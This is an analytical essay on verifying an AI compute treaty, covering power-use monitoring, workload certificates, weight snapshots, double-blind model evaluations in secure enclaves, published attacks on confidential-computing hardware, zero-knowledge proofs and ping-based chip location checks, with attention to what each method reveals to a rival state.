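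The rhythm's pace depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step, how the work is divided among the chips, the network and the hardware. A rival who sees the pace change suddenly can tell that the developer has changed one of these, but not which one.

The obvious protection is to report averages. If the power swings *f* times per second and each reading is an average over τ seconds, the fraction of the swing that remains is

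|sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|

Take a site with 10,000 chips that draws 10 megawatts while calculating and 7 while exchanging results, with 0.9 steps per second. Treating the 3-megawatt swing as a smooth wave gives these figures:

| Each reading averages over | Swing left in the record | What a rival can still see |
|---|---|---|
| An instant | 3 MW | Individual steps and brief pauses |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.1 MW | The pace of the steps |
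| 1 second | 0.33 MW | A faint rhythm, and pauses of a few seconds |
| 1 minute | At most 0.018 MW | When runs start, stop or break down |
| 1 hour | At most 0.0003 MW | The daily working pattern |
| 1 day | Practically nothing | Busy and quiet days |

Averaging readings over longer intervals to hide a workload's secrets can also hide violations. In the simulations, the detector caught 94 percent of training runs from five minutes of half-second averages, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With one-second averages, it caught 32 percent.

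Daily energy totals can hide even a large violation. Suppose the site calculates for two-thirds of each training step and exchanges results for the rest, so that training draws 9 megawatts on average. If serving customers also draws 9 megawatts, the site reports 216 megawatt-hours a day whether it serves customers for all 24 hours or secretly trains for 12 of them. Even for one chip, it is hard to infer much about the work from average power alone. *Minos* (2026), a study of power use on an AMD MI300X, found that a language model produced power spikes throughout its run, while a scientific program mostly idled between rare, large bursts.

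Whether the lost detail matters depends on the treaty's threshold. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 chips that train for half of every day need about 580 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 chips need about 58. Until January 2025, the United States required developers to report training runs of that size. If a treaty set its threshold that high, inspectors could accept daily totals from small sites and require finer readings only from the largest, provided they had some way to stop small sites from sharing a run.

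The site could also keep the fast readings on site and release only a conclusion. Kimpson and colleagues' detector turns each five minutes of readings into a score and combines the scores over time. Against the best disguise they found, it caught 87 percent of runs within a day, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A program on site could run this test, report one answer a day, then erase the readings.

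That rate still means a false alarm about every ten days across 100 honest sites, and false alarms may be more frequent at real sites than in simulations. Some permitted work has a similar rhythm, such as testing a model on a long list of questions. Kimpson and colleagues suggest listing the harmless rhythms for each site, but the inspecting state would need access to the site's hardware to compile the list.

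If the inspecting state won't trust a one-word answer, the inspected state can commit to its records now and disclose a few of them later. Each hour, the site hands over a salted hash of that hour's readings. After 90 days there are 2,160 hashes, and the inspecting state picks 100 of those hours at random for a protected facility to examine. If hidden training took place in 5 percent of the hours, the check has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of them. If it took place in 1 percent, the chance is 63 percent. The readings from the other 2,060 hours stay private. A hash shows only that the site hasn't changed its record since handing over the hash, so the readings still have to come from a meter that the operator can't tamper with.

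### Workload certificates

Power readings may show that a site trained a model, but they can't show which model it was or what data went into it. Workload certificates are meant to identify both. In the design that Baker and colleagues outline, the operator labels each job as training or inference and declares where in the chips' memory the weights and data will be. System software on the chips checks these claims against the running job and signs a certificate. The certificate can link the model to its code and data through their hashes.

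The inspecting state needs to know that every large job has a certificate and that the certified jobs followed the rules. The chips can count the certificates they issue, to stop the operator from discarding any. Each certificate can also state the chip-hours used, so that a missing certificate leaves some chip-hours unaccounted for.

Even if hashes conceal the contents of each workload, a series of certificates records the progress of a research program. Developers usually test an idea in small runs before they commit to a large one. A rival that sees 40 short training jobs of increasing size, followed by one that occupies 20,000 chips, can guess that the small runs went well. If the large job ends after three days and an almost identical one begins, something probably went wrong.

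Certificates may also list the chips that took part, because otherwise an operator could slip unmonitored chips into the cluster. This list, combined with the identifiers in the chips' signed reports, shows how the state divides its chips among companies, laboratories and the army.

The inspected state can prevent much of this by having the software check the certificates on site and release only a total and a pass-or-fail result. But the software is a greater danger than the certificates, because to check what a job really does, it must be able to read the job's code and memory, including the weights. Joint approval of updates, suggested earlier for firmware, therefore matters even more here. Baker and colleagues list the checking method as an unsolved research problem, so neither side can yet examine a finished version.

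### Snapshots of the weights

The most detailed record in these proposals contains the model weights themselves. In Shavit's proposal, which much of the later work on logging builds on, the chip's firmware interrupts the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in his example calculation. The firmware copies the part of the model in that chip's memory to storage controlled by the inspected country. It also hashes the copy, and either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspecting country trusts.

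Inspectors later examine a random selection of chips and collect the hashes. For each hash, the inspected state must have a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order and intermediate copies of the weights. The state gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript. The original transcript goes into a trusted cluster, where a program repeats short segments of the training and checks that the results come close to the recorded weights. The weights never reach the inspecting state in readable form, and the copies can stay in the inspected state's territory until a challenge.

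Inspectors can select chips at random and examine only a few if the treaty covers only very large runs. For a state with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that examining 60 chips a year gives a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within 30 days of its end. A lower threshold would make inspection far more intrusive, because catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require examining about 24,300 chips.

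Shavit's hashes are unsalted, so chips that hold the same portion of a finished model produce the same hash. This would help a rival of the inspected state estimate how many chips serve each model. Salting the hashes would prevent this.

The other problem is that chips sending their hashes to a server may stop working if the server stops responding. In Shavit's design, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. Keeping the hashes on the chip avoids this and also works at sites with no outside connection.

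The check may also miss a forged transcript. Shavit left open how to rule out forgery, and two years later Baker and colleagues still described the known methods as rules of thumb. One of their remedies is to demand more intermediate results from each job, so an honest state has to keep more of them when the test is weaker.

### The archive as a target

The stored originals may be the most dangerous thing the system produces. With one snapshot per chip every ten days, a site with 100,000 chips makes 10,000 snapshots a day. If each holds 10 gigabytes, they add 100 terabytes a day, as much data as 100 complete copies of a trillion-weight model. A finished model's weights stay the same, so a thief could assemble a working copy from portions saved on different days.

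The transcripts may be worth even more to a rival than the model itself, because they also show how to build the next one. Shavit notes that inspectors can't tell whether a portion of weights came from a large run or a small one without the matching transcript, so the state needs a transcript for every training run they might sample, not only the largest. The archive therefore includes records of failed experiments, which could save a competitor months of work.

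Checks on inference also collect users' prompts, which may contain medical records or classified intelligence. Some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data stored, and a duty to keep logs would conflict with that promise. Cost won't limit the collection, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing such data costs about 0.01 percent as much as processing it with a large model.

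Several proposals would make the archive smaller or harder to steal. The state could store the data encrypted in a guarded building, or let large customers keep their own records and produce them on request. It could also exempt customers with little data, and delete records after a few days if nothing looks wrong.

Sampling can shrink the archive much further. At the end of each day, the site gives the inspecting state a salted hash of every exchange with a user. The inspecting state picks some at random, and the site deletes the rest. If it picks 3,200, as in the earlier example of random checks, the site keeps that many exchanges from the day instead of perhaps a hundred million. The inspecting state has to choose after the day's work is finished. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator who learns the choice earlier could change what it runs in response.

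Once files are deleted, the inspecting state cannot check them again. Baker and colleagues also suggest saving programs so that inspectors can re-examine them when better methods exist. This might deter a state from a slow violation, but it requires keeping some of the most sensitive files for years. A treaty could limit long storage to the code of the largest runs and let the inspected state destroy users' data and intermediate weights after each inspection.

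Deleting too much data, or losing the archive, can also make an honest state look guilty. Shavit compares the system to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. If the archive burns down or an enemy wipes it, the state can't produce the originals to match the hashes that the inspecting state holds. The natural precaution is to keep a second copy elsewhere, but that gives thieves another place to steal the data from.

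## Testing a secret model without seeing it

A usage log may show that a site trained a large model, but it can't show what the finished model can do. If a treaty bans models that could help someone build a biological weapon, inspectors will want to test the model itself. The inspected state can't give them the weights, because a rival could keep a copy. The inspecting state also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to give harmless answers to those questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides' secrets, and that current methods neglect the tester's in particular.

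### How the test would run

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the idea with an old puzzle. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither will tell the other how much money they have. Each sends the figure to a protected computer, which runs a program that both have read, announces who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. In a model test, one secret is the weights and the other is the list of questions:

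1. Both states read the code that will run the test. Each builds the program from that code and notes its hash.
2. One state starts a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's processor encrypts. The machine creates a new pair of keys for this test.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash of the loaded software and the machine's new public key. Each state compares the hash with its own.
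4. The inspected state encrypts the weights so that only this machine can read them, and sends them in. The inspecting state does the same with its questions.
5. Once both states have approved the run, the machine carries out the test, signs the result and sends it to whichever side the agreement names. It then erases its memory.

The signed result should include a salted commitment to the weights that matches the one in the site's usage logs. Otherwise the state could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one.

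If the inspected state hosts the machine, it could switch the machine off during a test that it expects to fail, so the treaty would need a rule for unfinished tests.

### What the pilots tested

Three organizations took part in the first pilot in 2024: the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body since renamed the AI Security Institute; the AI company Anthropic; and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the pilot used one Nvidia H100 in an AMD-protected server on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret model. Five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's secret tests.

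The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the people involved spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organizations could jointly approve a computation, but neither entrusted a real secret to the hardware. The tester could also see the model's full architecture, which a real developer would want to hide.

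In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with confidential questions. The testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

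These tests were a real advance, but their security depended heavily on trusting Google. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask, Messing and colleagues base the method's security on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chipmaker will not collude against the user. That assumption may be reasonable when an American nonprofit tests a commercial model, but a Chinese inspector testing an American military model on an American cloud with American chips would have no reason to accept it.

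### Secrets in the program and the answers

The first place a secret can leak is the program both sides have approved, because it handles the weights and the questions in readable form. The inspected state has to make sure the test code doesn't copy weights into the results, and the inspecting state that the code running the model doesn't send the questions to the developer.

Each side may also want to hide part of its own code, because a developer's code for running a model can contain valuable methods and a tester's code can reveal what the tester is looking for. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest letting each side black out the sensitive parts, while a checking tool confirms that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list. The list would allow a function that adds two tables of numbers, for instance, but not one that opens a network connection.

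In the Gemini tests, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, because the model depended on Google's proprietary functions and replacing them all with open ones would have been too large an engineering project. AVERI knew this and went ahead with the tests. Outsiders couldn't fully check the operating system either. Its source code is public, but they can't rebuild an identical copy and compare the hashes, because each build includes a private signing key.

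Test results can also leak information. In the AVERI test, the model's answers left the protected machine and AVERI's staff graded them. This revealed little, because Google already sells access to the model. Releasing a secret model's answers would be a serious disclosure, because a rival could use them to train its own model. A thousand answers of 500 words each come to about 24 million bits. The inspected state would want the grading program to run inside the machine too and release only a pass or a fail.

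Even a harmless-looking score can leak secret data. If the program returns a 64-bit number for each test, malicious test code could hide a 256-bit key in four scores.

The danger grows if inspectors look inside the model while it runs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, argues that questions and answers alone can't reliably reveal suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that the developer failed to remove. Its design gives testers selected internal signals, but not the weights, through a standard interface, and limits how much data can leave through a controlled exit. This would allow better tests, but the inspected state would have to examine the test code even more carefully, because internal signals depend directly on the weights.

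The choice of hardware also reveals something about a model's size. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. If the whole model was in that memory and each weight took one byte, it has at most 80 billion weights.

### Links between chips

Larger models need several chips, so data has to travel between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measures the speed of protected training and inference on eight B200 chips in one server, but assumes the protection is secure. Together, the chips have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion one-byte weights, so inspectors could in principle test a very large model on one machine.

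Models that don't fit in one server are harder to protect, because data has to cross a network between machines. Encryption hides the contents of messages but not their timing or size, which can reveal how the developer divided up the model. The organizers of the 2024 pilot named this kind of leak as a problem for future research. Two years later, Trask, Messing and colleagues still listed tests across many servers as a next step.

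### The security record

All of this depends on the processor keeping its data secret. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protections during 2024, or about one a week. If all 55 affected a site that took 40 days to install each fix, the site would have about six known, unfixed flaws at any time. Few sites would be exposed to all 55, but a state defending its most valuable model has to worry about each one that applies.

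Updates can fix many flaws of this kind. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit something more basic, the connection between the processor and its memory. In each, the attacker puts a small circuit board called an interposer between the two.

According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, affect its older servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap read encrypted memory and worked out secrets from it. Battering RAM could also alter protected memory, and it worked against both AMD and Intel. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.

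In the third attack, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to newer servers with DDR5 memory. They built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, though earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and other signing keys from an AMD-protected one. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software with no protection. In a treaty test, the inspected state could receive a valid attestation report and then send its weights to an unprotected machine, where anyone in the room could read them.

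AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because AMD doesn't design this protection to resist physical attacks. Intel took the same position and told the researchers that no update could change how its existing processors encrypt memory. When The Hacker News (2025) covered TEE.fail that October, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

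The attacks of 2026 were worse. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a device that costs $159 in parts and takes an intruder minutes to install. It interferes with memory, whereas TEE.fail only reads it. By also controlling the server's software, the researchers read the memory of a protected machine on a current Intel system and made their own machine pass attestation as if it were running trusted software.

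Several other attacks needed no extra hardware:

- StackWarp, published in January, let the operator of an AMD server run its own code inside a protected machine. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and told SecurityWeek that it had released patches for servers in July 2025.
- Fabricked, published in April, gave the operator of an AMD server full access to protected memory and could forge attestation reports. It worked every time, Tom's Hardware reported.
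- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret behind an AMD server chip's attestation keys, using software alone.
- Mior and Skyfall, published in November, both read protected memory on AMD servers, and Mior could also fake the signed report.

Repairs can take months. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD's processor updates for Skyfall and Mior are dated August 12, but AMD planned to give server makers the complete Skyfall update only in November and the Mior update in December. Server owners then have to install them.

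Even when encryption works properly, an operator can often see which parts of memory a program uses, though not what they contain. AMD's *TDXRay*, a notice about research on Intel's protection, describes such traces as a known behavior that AMD's own product doesn't promise to hide. Which memory a program uses can depend on the text it is processing, so the operator might learn something about the hidden questions. Gloria Z points out that chip performance counters can leak secrets too. If a treaty used these counters for usage logs, they would therefore have to be switched off, or their readings hidden, during a protected test.

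### When a state owns the building

Intel and AMD have a defensible reason for leaving physical attacks out. They sell these products mainly to cloud companies, which have guards, cameras and locked cages. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in such buildings are harder to attack physically. The typical threat is a dishonest administrator who controls the software, or a technician who might get a few minutes alone with a server. A cloud company also has a strong interest in catching such insiders, since its customers would leave if they learned it could read their data.

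In a state's own building, the guards work for the possible attacker. The state can order its technicians to help with an attack and forbid them to talk about it. It can give a laboratory months to study identical chips, or alter a server on its way to the site. It has far more to gain than a dishonest technician, and it can afford methods that cost thousands of times more than the published ones.

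A state could extract a trusted chip's key in its own laboratory, as Chuang and colleagues did, and use it later to forge a report without attacking the server used for the test.

What a host could gain depends on where the server is:

| Location of the server | What the host could gain by breaking the hardware |
|---|---|
| The inspected state | The secret questions, and the ability to forge a pass |
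| The inspecting state | The model weights, and the ability to forge a fail |
| A commercial cloud in a third country | Either secret, for itself or for a government that puts pressure on it |

The inspected state is safest when the server is on its own territory. The host then already has the weights, so the remaining dangers are the test program, the chip's firmware and any data that leaves with the result. But the inspecting state would have little reason to trust a pass, so it would push for a server elsewhere, where the inspected state's weights are most exposed. This conflict is the best argument for a site that both states guard.

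A partial remedy is for both states to list particular processors that they know are in a secure place, and to accept reports only from those. A key stolen from any other chip would then be useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain networks are already introducing such lists.

It might also help with a flaw in how users connect to protected machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user has checked a genuine one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. If an inspected state's connection were diverted this way, it would encrypt its weights with a key that lets the attacker decrypt them. Carrying the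 encrypted weights to the site on a disk wouldn't help if the key came over the same connection, so the two states should exchange keys in person or through a channel that both control.

### Whether the hardware can become trustworthy

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. Outsiders can't inspect a chip's design, production or supply chain well enough to know that the protections work as described. An auditor who is let into the factory can check more, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor.

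She is nevertheless optimistic that years of hostile testing can bring the physical and side-channel attacks under control. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish open designs for security chips, and some open designs are in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on protected hardware, so large companies have a commercial reason to improve that hardware. Inspectors could then adapt existing equipment instead of persuading companies to install something new.

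Trask, Messing and colleagues are even more hopeful. They see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck now, and want people to be able to check a protected test as easily as they look for the padlock in a web browser. Chuang and colleagues, who broke the hardware's security, expect attacks on the memory connection to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the opponent. Google and AVERI mainly wanted to keep test questions from leaking into future training data. Neither was likely to solder a device onto the other's server, so current hardware is probably good enough for them, but it isn't good enough for two rival states.

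Commercial demand may not close that gap. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers resisted the kind of attack used in TEE.fail because it encrypted the same data differently each time. Intel dropped that safeguard from its server products when it raised the memory they could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Customers needed the capacity, and most trusted their cloud company to guard the servers. Gloria Z doubts that companies gain much from resisting the most extreme adversaries, so states that want hardware that can do so will probably have to pay for its development. Even then, an open design won't prove that the factory followed it.

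### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The inspected state runs the model on its own computers, with its own software, and produces a proof that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights. The inspecting state can check the proof on any computer and learns nothing from it about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

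This works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Suppose someone states that multiplying tables *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, gives *C*. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

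*A*(*B r*) = *C r*

This takes only about *n*² steps. If the numbers in *r* come from a set of *p* possible values, in the kind of arithmetic that such proofs use, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, and *p* can be extremely large. A zero-knowledge proof applies similar checks to every stage of the model, but it uses commitments instead of the numbers themselves, so the checker never sees *A* or *B*.

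In a treaty test, the inspected state would first commit to its model's weights. The inspecting state would then send a question, and the inspected state would return the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Because it committed first, the inspected state can't switch to a less dangerous model after reading the question.

A zero-knowledge proof of this kind hides the model but not the test, whereas protected hardware can hide both. The inspected state therefore gets to read each question, which makes that question useless for later tests, and it can infer from the full set which dangers its rival is worried about. The inspecting state sees the answers and normally learns the model's architecture, which it needs to check the proof. The proof applies only to the model that the inspected state chose to submit, so it doesn't show which models the site's other chips are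 running.

The main obstacle is speed. Producing such a proof makes inference several orders of magnitude slower, according to Gloria Z. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* proved one complete calculation by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours. A test with 1,000 questions would take 800 days on one such setup, or one day on 800 of them. That would be a large but not unreasonable demand on a state with 100,000 chips, provided that engineers can divide so large a proof among many chips.

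Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues also published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image model with 10 million weights. A trillion-weight model is 100,000 times larger, and its training takes many thousands of steps, each with far more data. To check a large training run, inspectors would still need to repeat parts of it with the real weights and data inside a protected facility, as Shavit proposed.

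## Location checks and the exposure of data centers and military sites

Testing a submitted model can't rule out forbidden work at an undeclared site. Inspectors therefore want to know where all of a state's chips are.

The leading way to check a chip's location is to time how quickly it answers a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favors this method over GPS because equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal.

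### How timing limits distance

One timed exchange, called a ping, has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

As in attestation, the random number keeps the chip from preparing its reply in advance.

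In a vacuum, light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The glass of an optical fiber slows it to about 200. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signals have covered at most 200*t* kilometers, and half of that was the way back. The distance *d* between the chip and the landmark is therefore

*d* ≤ 200*t* / 2 = 100*t* kilometers

A chip that responds to a landmark server in Tokyo within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometers of Tokyo. No part of China is that close, so an export official can conclude that the chip is not in China. The official can learn almost nothing else about the site from the timing, because a circle of that radius covers about 3 million square kilometers.

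Winding cables, busy routers and the time the chip spends signing all lengthen the trip, which makes the circle larger but still leaves the chip inside it. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but making it seem closer is harder. The owner could extract the chip's key and answer from a computer near the landmark, or build a radio link, since radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond. An inspector who suspects a radio link should use 150*t* instead of 100*t*, and the Tokyo chip would then have to answer within about 6.7 milliseconds.

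In a later technical plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and uses the shortest round-trip time. Most GPUs can't run the exchange by themselves, so the server's main processor relays their signed messages.

### Three landmarks

With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. Suppose three landmarks are each 300 kilometers from a chip, in evenly spaced directions. Light would need 3 milliseconds for each round trip, but detours add another 1.5 milliseconds, so each landmark measures 4.5 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 450 kilometers. The table shows how large an area the chip could be in.

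| Landmarks | Distance from the chip | Round trip | Area where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 km | 4.5 ms | 636,000 km² |
| Two | 300 km | 4.5 ms | 196,000 km² |
| Three | 300 km | 4.5 ms | 93,000 km², about the size of Portugal |
| A full ring of landmarks | 300 km | 4.5 ms | 71,000 km² |
| Three | 50 km | 1 ms | 9,500 km², about the size of Cyprus |

Adding landmarks to the ring soon stops helping, because the extra 1.5 milliseconds leave 150 kilometers of uncertainty in every direction. Nearer landmarks locate a site much more precisely, because short routes usually have fewer detours. An inspecting state that wants to find a particular site, not just the country it is in, will therefore ask for landmarks inside the inspected state's territory.

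The technical plan cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that located computers in Europe to within 100 kilometers using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study by Sheng and colleagues that did about as well in the United States with 450. The best figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometers. Specifying an area of that size on the globe takes about 17 bits of information, while specifying a ten-meter square takes about 42.

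Narrowing the area where a chip could be leads to more mistakes. In the technical plan, the landmarks first ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance. Engineers then draw a curve giving the maximum distance for each delay, which holds for about 95 percent of the measurements. This gives tighter circles than the speed of light does, but about one in 20 will leave out the chip's true position. If ten landmarks check a chip at its declared location and their errors are independent, the chip has about a 40 percent chance of falling outside at least one circle. The plan therefore uses a calculation that tolerates a few wrong circles, and flags a chip only when suspicious readings recur over hours or days.

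Such errors may affect Chinese sites more than American ones. According to the plan, China's internet filtering and network layout are likely to produce longer delays and unexpected routes. This hardly matters to an American export official checking only whether a chip has left Malaysia, but under a reciprocal treaty, compliant Chinese sites would come under suspicion more often.

### What travels with the timing

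The timing is the least revealing part of a ping. The landmark also receives the chip's identity, which is needed to match the reply to a chip, and the internet address the reply came from. An address often identifies the organization that owns the network, so a reply from an address registered to a defense ministry would reveal who has the chip without any distance calculation.

Checking a suspicious result can expose still more of the network. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests tracing the route messages take, looking up the addresses in databases, and asking internet providers how they built their networks. An honest state with an unusual network layout would have to explain it to its rival.

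The plan also requires owners to let the pings through their firewalls, which normally block such messages. A site with 10,000 chips would have to keep its servers reachable from outside, which its security staff would want to prevent.

Inspectors can learn the most from changes over time. IAPS suggests recording each chip's usual delay in responding to a landmark and investigating any sudden rise or fall, because the chip may have moved. This works even if the measurements can't show where the chip was originally. If the delay for 2,000 chips goes from a steady 3 milliseconds to 5, somebody has probably moved them or changed the site's internet connection.

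### How a country-level answer can expose the army

Suppose two states agree to share only coarse location data. Once a day, the inspecting state receives each chip's identifier and either "in the country" or "no answer". It receives no delay measurements or addresses.

Suppose 4,000 chips stop responding to location checks on May 3 and start again on May 15, still in the same country. Sales records show that a cloud company bought all of them, and the company's other 20,000 chips responded every day in between. The inspecting state can infer that somebody took 12 days to move the 4,000 chips to another building and reconnect them. The sales records also list the chip model, so the state can calculate that the new site performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It can then search satellite images from those 12 days for trucks.

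Chips that permanently stop responding to location checks can also reveal what kind of site they are in. A company whose chips had broken down would probably ask for replacements. If four thousand chips stop responding together and the company doesn't ask for replacements, they have most likely been moved to a site with no internet connection. Armies and intelligence services run many such sites.

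Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's country reveals little about who uses it, since a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is true of a single location check, but the chip's permanent identifier links months of checks to the record of who bought it, and together they can point to a user.

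### The fear of targeting

There is good evidence that location data collected for harmless purposes can expose armies. Krebs on Security (2024) describes how Erik Rye and David Levin of the University of Maryland used Apple's service for helping phones find their position. Apple's devices record the identifiers and locations of nearby Wi-Fi routers. When the researchers asked about one router, the service returned the positions of up to 400 others nearby, and within a year the researchers had mapped more than two billion routers.

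Starlink satellite terminals, which both armies in Ukraine use, contain such routers. Rye and Levin located at least 3,722 terminals in the country. They also found what looked like soldiers' own devices, which revealed military positions and places where troops gathered before deployment. In 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of bases in Afghanistan and Syria, where soldiers had gone jogging with the app switched on.

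A ping is much less precise than the tracking in these cases. It can locate a chip to within about 30 kilometers at best, while Apple's data is accurate to a few meters. The cases are more relevant to the danger of permanent identifiers, which let Rye and Levin follow a router from a soldier's home to the front. Starlink began giving its routers changing identifiers in 2023, and Rye and Levin could later locate far fewer of them. The per-round pseudonyms described earlier for attestation would make chips harder to track in the same way.

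Data centers are also real targets. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data center in an early missile attack. In March 2026 Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. When these attacks happened, no treaty required chips to report their location.

A ping that places a chip within a circle of 3,200 square kilometers isn't precise enough to aim a missile. An attacker still has to search the circle, and how hard that is depends mostly on the size of the site. At about a kilowatt per chip, a site with 100,000 chips draws 100 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are easy to see from space, so a rival has probably found it already. A military cluster of 500 chips draws half a megawatt and fits inside an ordinary office building. The same circle might contain thousands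 of such buildings, and the ping can't be used to tell which one holds the chips.

Location checks probably cost mid-sized sites the most secrecy. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 10 megawatts, which is enough to leave visible traces but not enough to stand out in a whole country. A check that narrowed the search from a continent to one district would make such a site much easier to find. Epoch AI has located 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips from public sources, so many sites of this kind may still be undiscovered.

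Baker and colleagues cite as a precedent the superpowers' exchange of nuclear base locations, which shows that rivals can accept such disclosure when they gain enough from it. But both countries also had submarines whose positions they kept secret, and anyone who attacked the bases risked nuclear retaliation. A data center has no secret backup unless its owner builds one, and attacking it could look less risky because it might kill few people. The precedent is therefore much weaker for the computers that an army depends on in a war than for large commercial sites.

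Regular pings would also help an attacker assess the damage after a strike. Rye and Levin tracked routers in Gaza during the war and saw them disappear from Apple's data as bombs and power cuts took them offline. After a month, only 28 percent of the original routers remained. If 8,000 of a site's 10,000 chips stop responding an hour after a missile lands, the attacker knows that the strike worked. A treaty could allow either side to suspend location checks as soon as fighting starts.

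### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares ways for the United States to find exported chips that smugglers have diverted. It judges each by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner lists five categories of methods: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and electronic location methods. The last category includes GPS, pings, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

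Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET therefore recommends pings, with inspectors following up on suspicious cases. It also warns that such checks have serious shortcomings, which policymakers have paid too little attention to.

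CSET's four criteria don't include how much the chips' owner has to disclose. That is reasonable in a study of export control, but an inspected state would want disclosure as a fifth criterion. Pings would do fairly well on it because they give the least precise location. According to IAPS, GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 meters, and methods based on nearby radio transmitters to between 50 and 500 meters in most cities. Both reveal a building or a city block, and a cheating owner can fake both. Pings are also the hardest to fake, so the interests of the inspectors and the inspected state partly coincide.

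Timing alone may not show which side of a border a data center is on. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore proposes adding authenticated satellite positioning at data centers close to a forbidden country. Such a site would have to install an antenna and report its exact coordinates. An extra landmark server nearby would often show which side the site is on while revealing less about its location.

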